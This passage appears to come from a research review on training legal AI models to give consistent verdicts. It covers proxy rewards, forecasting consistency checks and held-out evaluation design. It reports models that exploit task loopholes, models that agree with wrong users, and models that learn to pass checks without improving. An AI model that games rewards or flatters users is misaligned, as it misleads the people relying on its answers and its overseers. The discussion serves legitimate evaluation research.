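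Kang and colleagues warn that their rewards are only "computable proxies" for legal reasoning. Three legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. The correlation was weakest for sentencing, where the score is highest when the model gives the average sentence for the charge. For example, if theft sentences average 12 months with a standard deviation of six, a sentence of 24 months scores only $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, even if the case is unusually serious and 24 months is correct. This scoring rewards a model for treating unusual cases as ordinary ones. It may also explain part of the gain in accuracy, since the average is a good guess for most cases.

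The last row of the table is more relevant to consistency between cases. Legal collaborators edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases, and the researchers recorded how often the model's answer changed in the legally expected direction. That rate rose from 0.61 to 0.83. This test was not part of the reward, so the rise is evidence that the model learned more than how to score well on the rewarded checks.

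The consistency reward may not explain this gain, however. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues let the larger model start from the known outcome when writing its explanations. They then ran both stages as before, with the same rewards, but the final model responded correctly to only 60% of the edited facts. The gain depended heavily on explanations that reasoned forward from the facts. Kang and colleagues do not report this test for a model trained without the consistency reward, a comparison that would help separate the reward's effect from that of the explanations.

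### Whether a model learns only the check

Developers can train on only a limited number of checks, so it matters whether improvement on one spreads to others. In their forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to first work out the opposite question, which reduced its large errors on the negation check but not on the rewording and Bayes' rule checks.

Errors on the negation check fell from about 19 to five of 175 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. Rewording errors rose only from 13 to 18 of 104 questions, and errors on Bayes' rule rose just as little. With the same instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo improved on both negation, where its errors fell from 52.6% to 37.1%, and Bayes' rule, where they fell from 68.6% to 51.0%, but its rewording errors rose from 30.8% to 41.3%. Fluri and colleagues also tried telling the models to restate each question in a standard form before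 answering, but this didn't clearly reduce even the rewording errors it was meant to fix. The results are good evidence that improvement on one check need not spread to others, but weak evidence that it makes the others worse.

It is unclear how much of this applies to law. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues changed a prompt rather than training a model, and they asked for probabilities rather than verdicts. The legal equivalent would be to tell a model deciding on bail to consider the same defendant with a longer record before it answers. That might prevent some violations of the bail rule, but there is no obvious reason it would help the model ignore a change of wording. In forecasting, the negation and Bayes' rule checks both follow from the laws of probability, yet improvement on one didn't reliably carry over to the other. Legal checks have less in common, so we should not assume that improvement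 will carry over from one to another.

Newer work on forecasting supports the concern. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent. For example, if the model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the system changes both so that they sum to 100%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the system used, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate when compared with the actual outcomes.

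Among the models they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. This is compatible with the other result, because a better model may be both more accurate and more consistent, while forcing a weak model's answers to agree gives it no new knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of their checks.

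Training a model to forecast well may improve its consistency more broadly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for an eight-billion-parameter model trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. On the consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues, violations fell by 15% overall on one measure and by 4% on another. Rewording violations fell by 33% on the first measure, but the model became less consistent on negation.

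Consistency training can also reinforce a model's existing mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven training methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave in known ways. Some of these models exploited loopholes in their tasks, and consistency training reduced that behaviour in 63% of runs. Others agreed with users who were wrong, and consistency training reduced that behaviour in only 25% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that the agreeable answers survived because they were similar across prompts, while the loophole answers varied. A third group relied on misleading patterns in their training data, and consistency training helped these models about as often as it hurt them.

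One of the seven methods closely resembles training on an invariance rule. It trains the model to give the same answer to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it gave to the plain prompt. In law, a developer could train a model to repeat its verdict on an original case when it sees reworded copies. If the original verdict is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error on every copy and then passes the check. Africa and Mani note that similar training has worked well on models whose answers to the plain prompts were mostly sound. Their own models had artificial faults, and the effect on wrongful agreement almost disappeared in Llama models that already had standard training to follow instructions, so the danger may be smaller for commercial models.

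A developer who trains on consistency checks should therefore hold back whole types of check for the final test, not just some cases of each type, because a model that has learned to ignore one kind of rewording will probably pass new cases of the same kind. For example, the developer could train on rewordings and longer criminal records, then test on the 64 trade-secret cases and on facts that should change the verdict, so that a model can't pass by ignoring every small change.

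Paleka and colleagues suggest picking checks at random during training, or having a second model look for checks that the first will fail. Either would make it harder for the model to memorize a few checks, but a separate test would still be necessary. If the developer uses the held-back checks to choose between versions of a model, those checks become part of the training, and the next version needs new ones. The final test should also include cases that a binding precedent or a clear statute settles, because only those can show whether the model has become more accurate or just more consistent.
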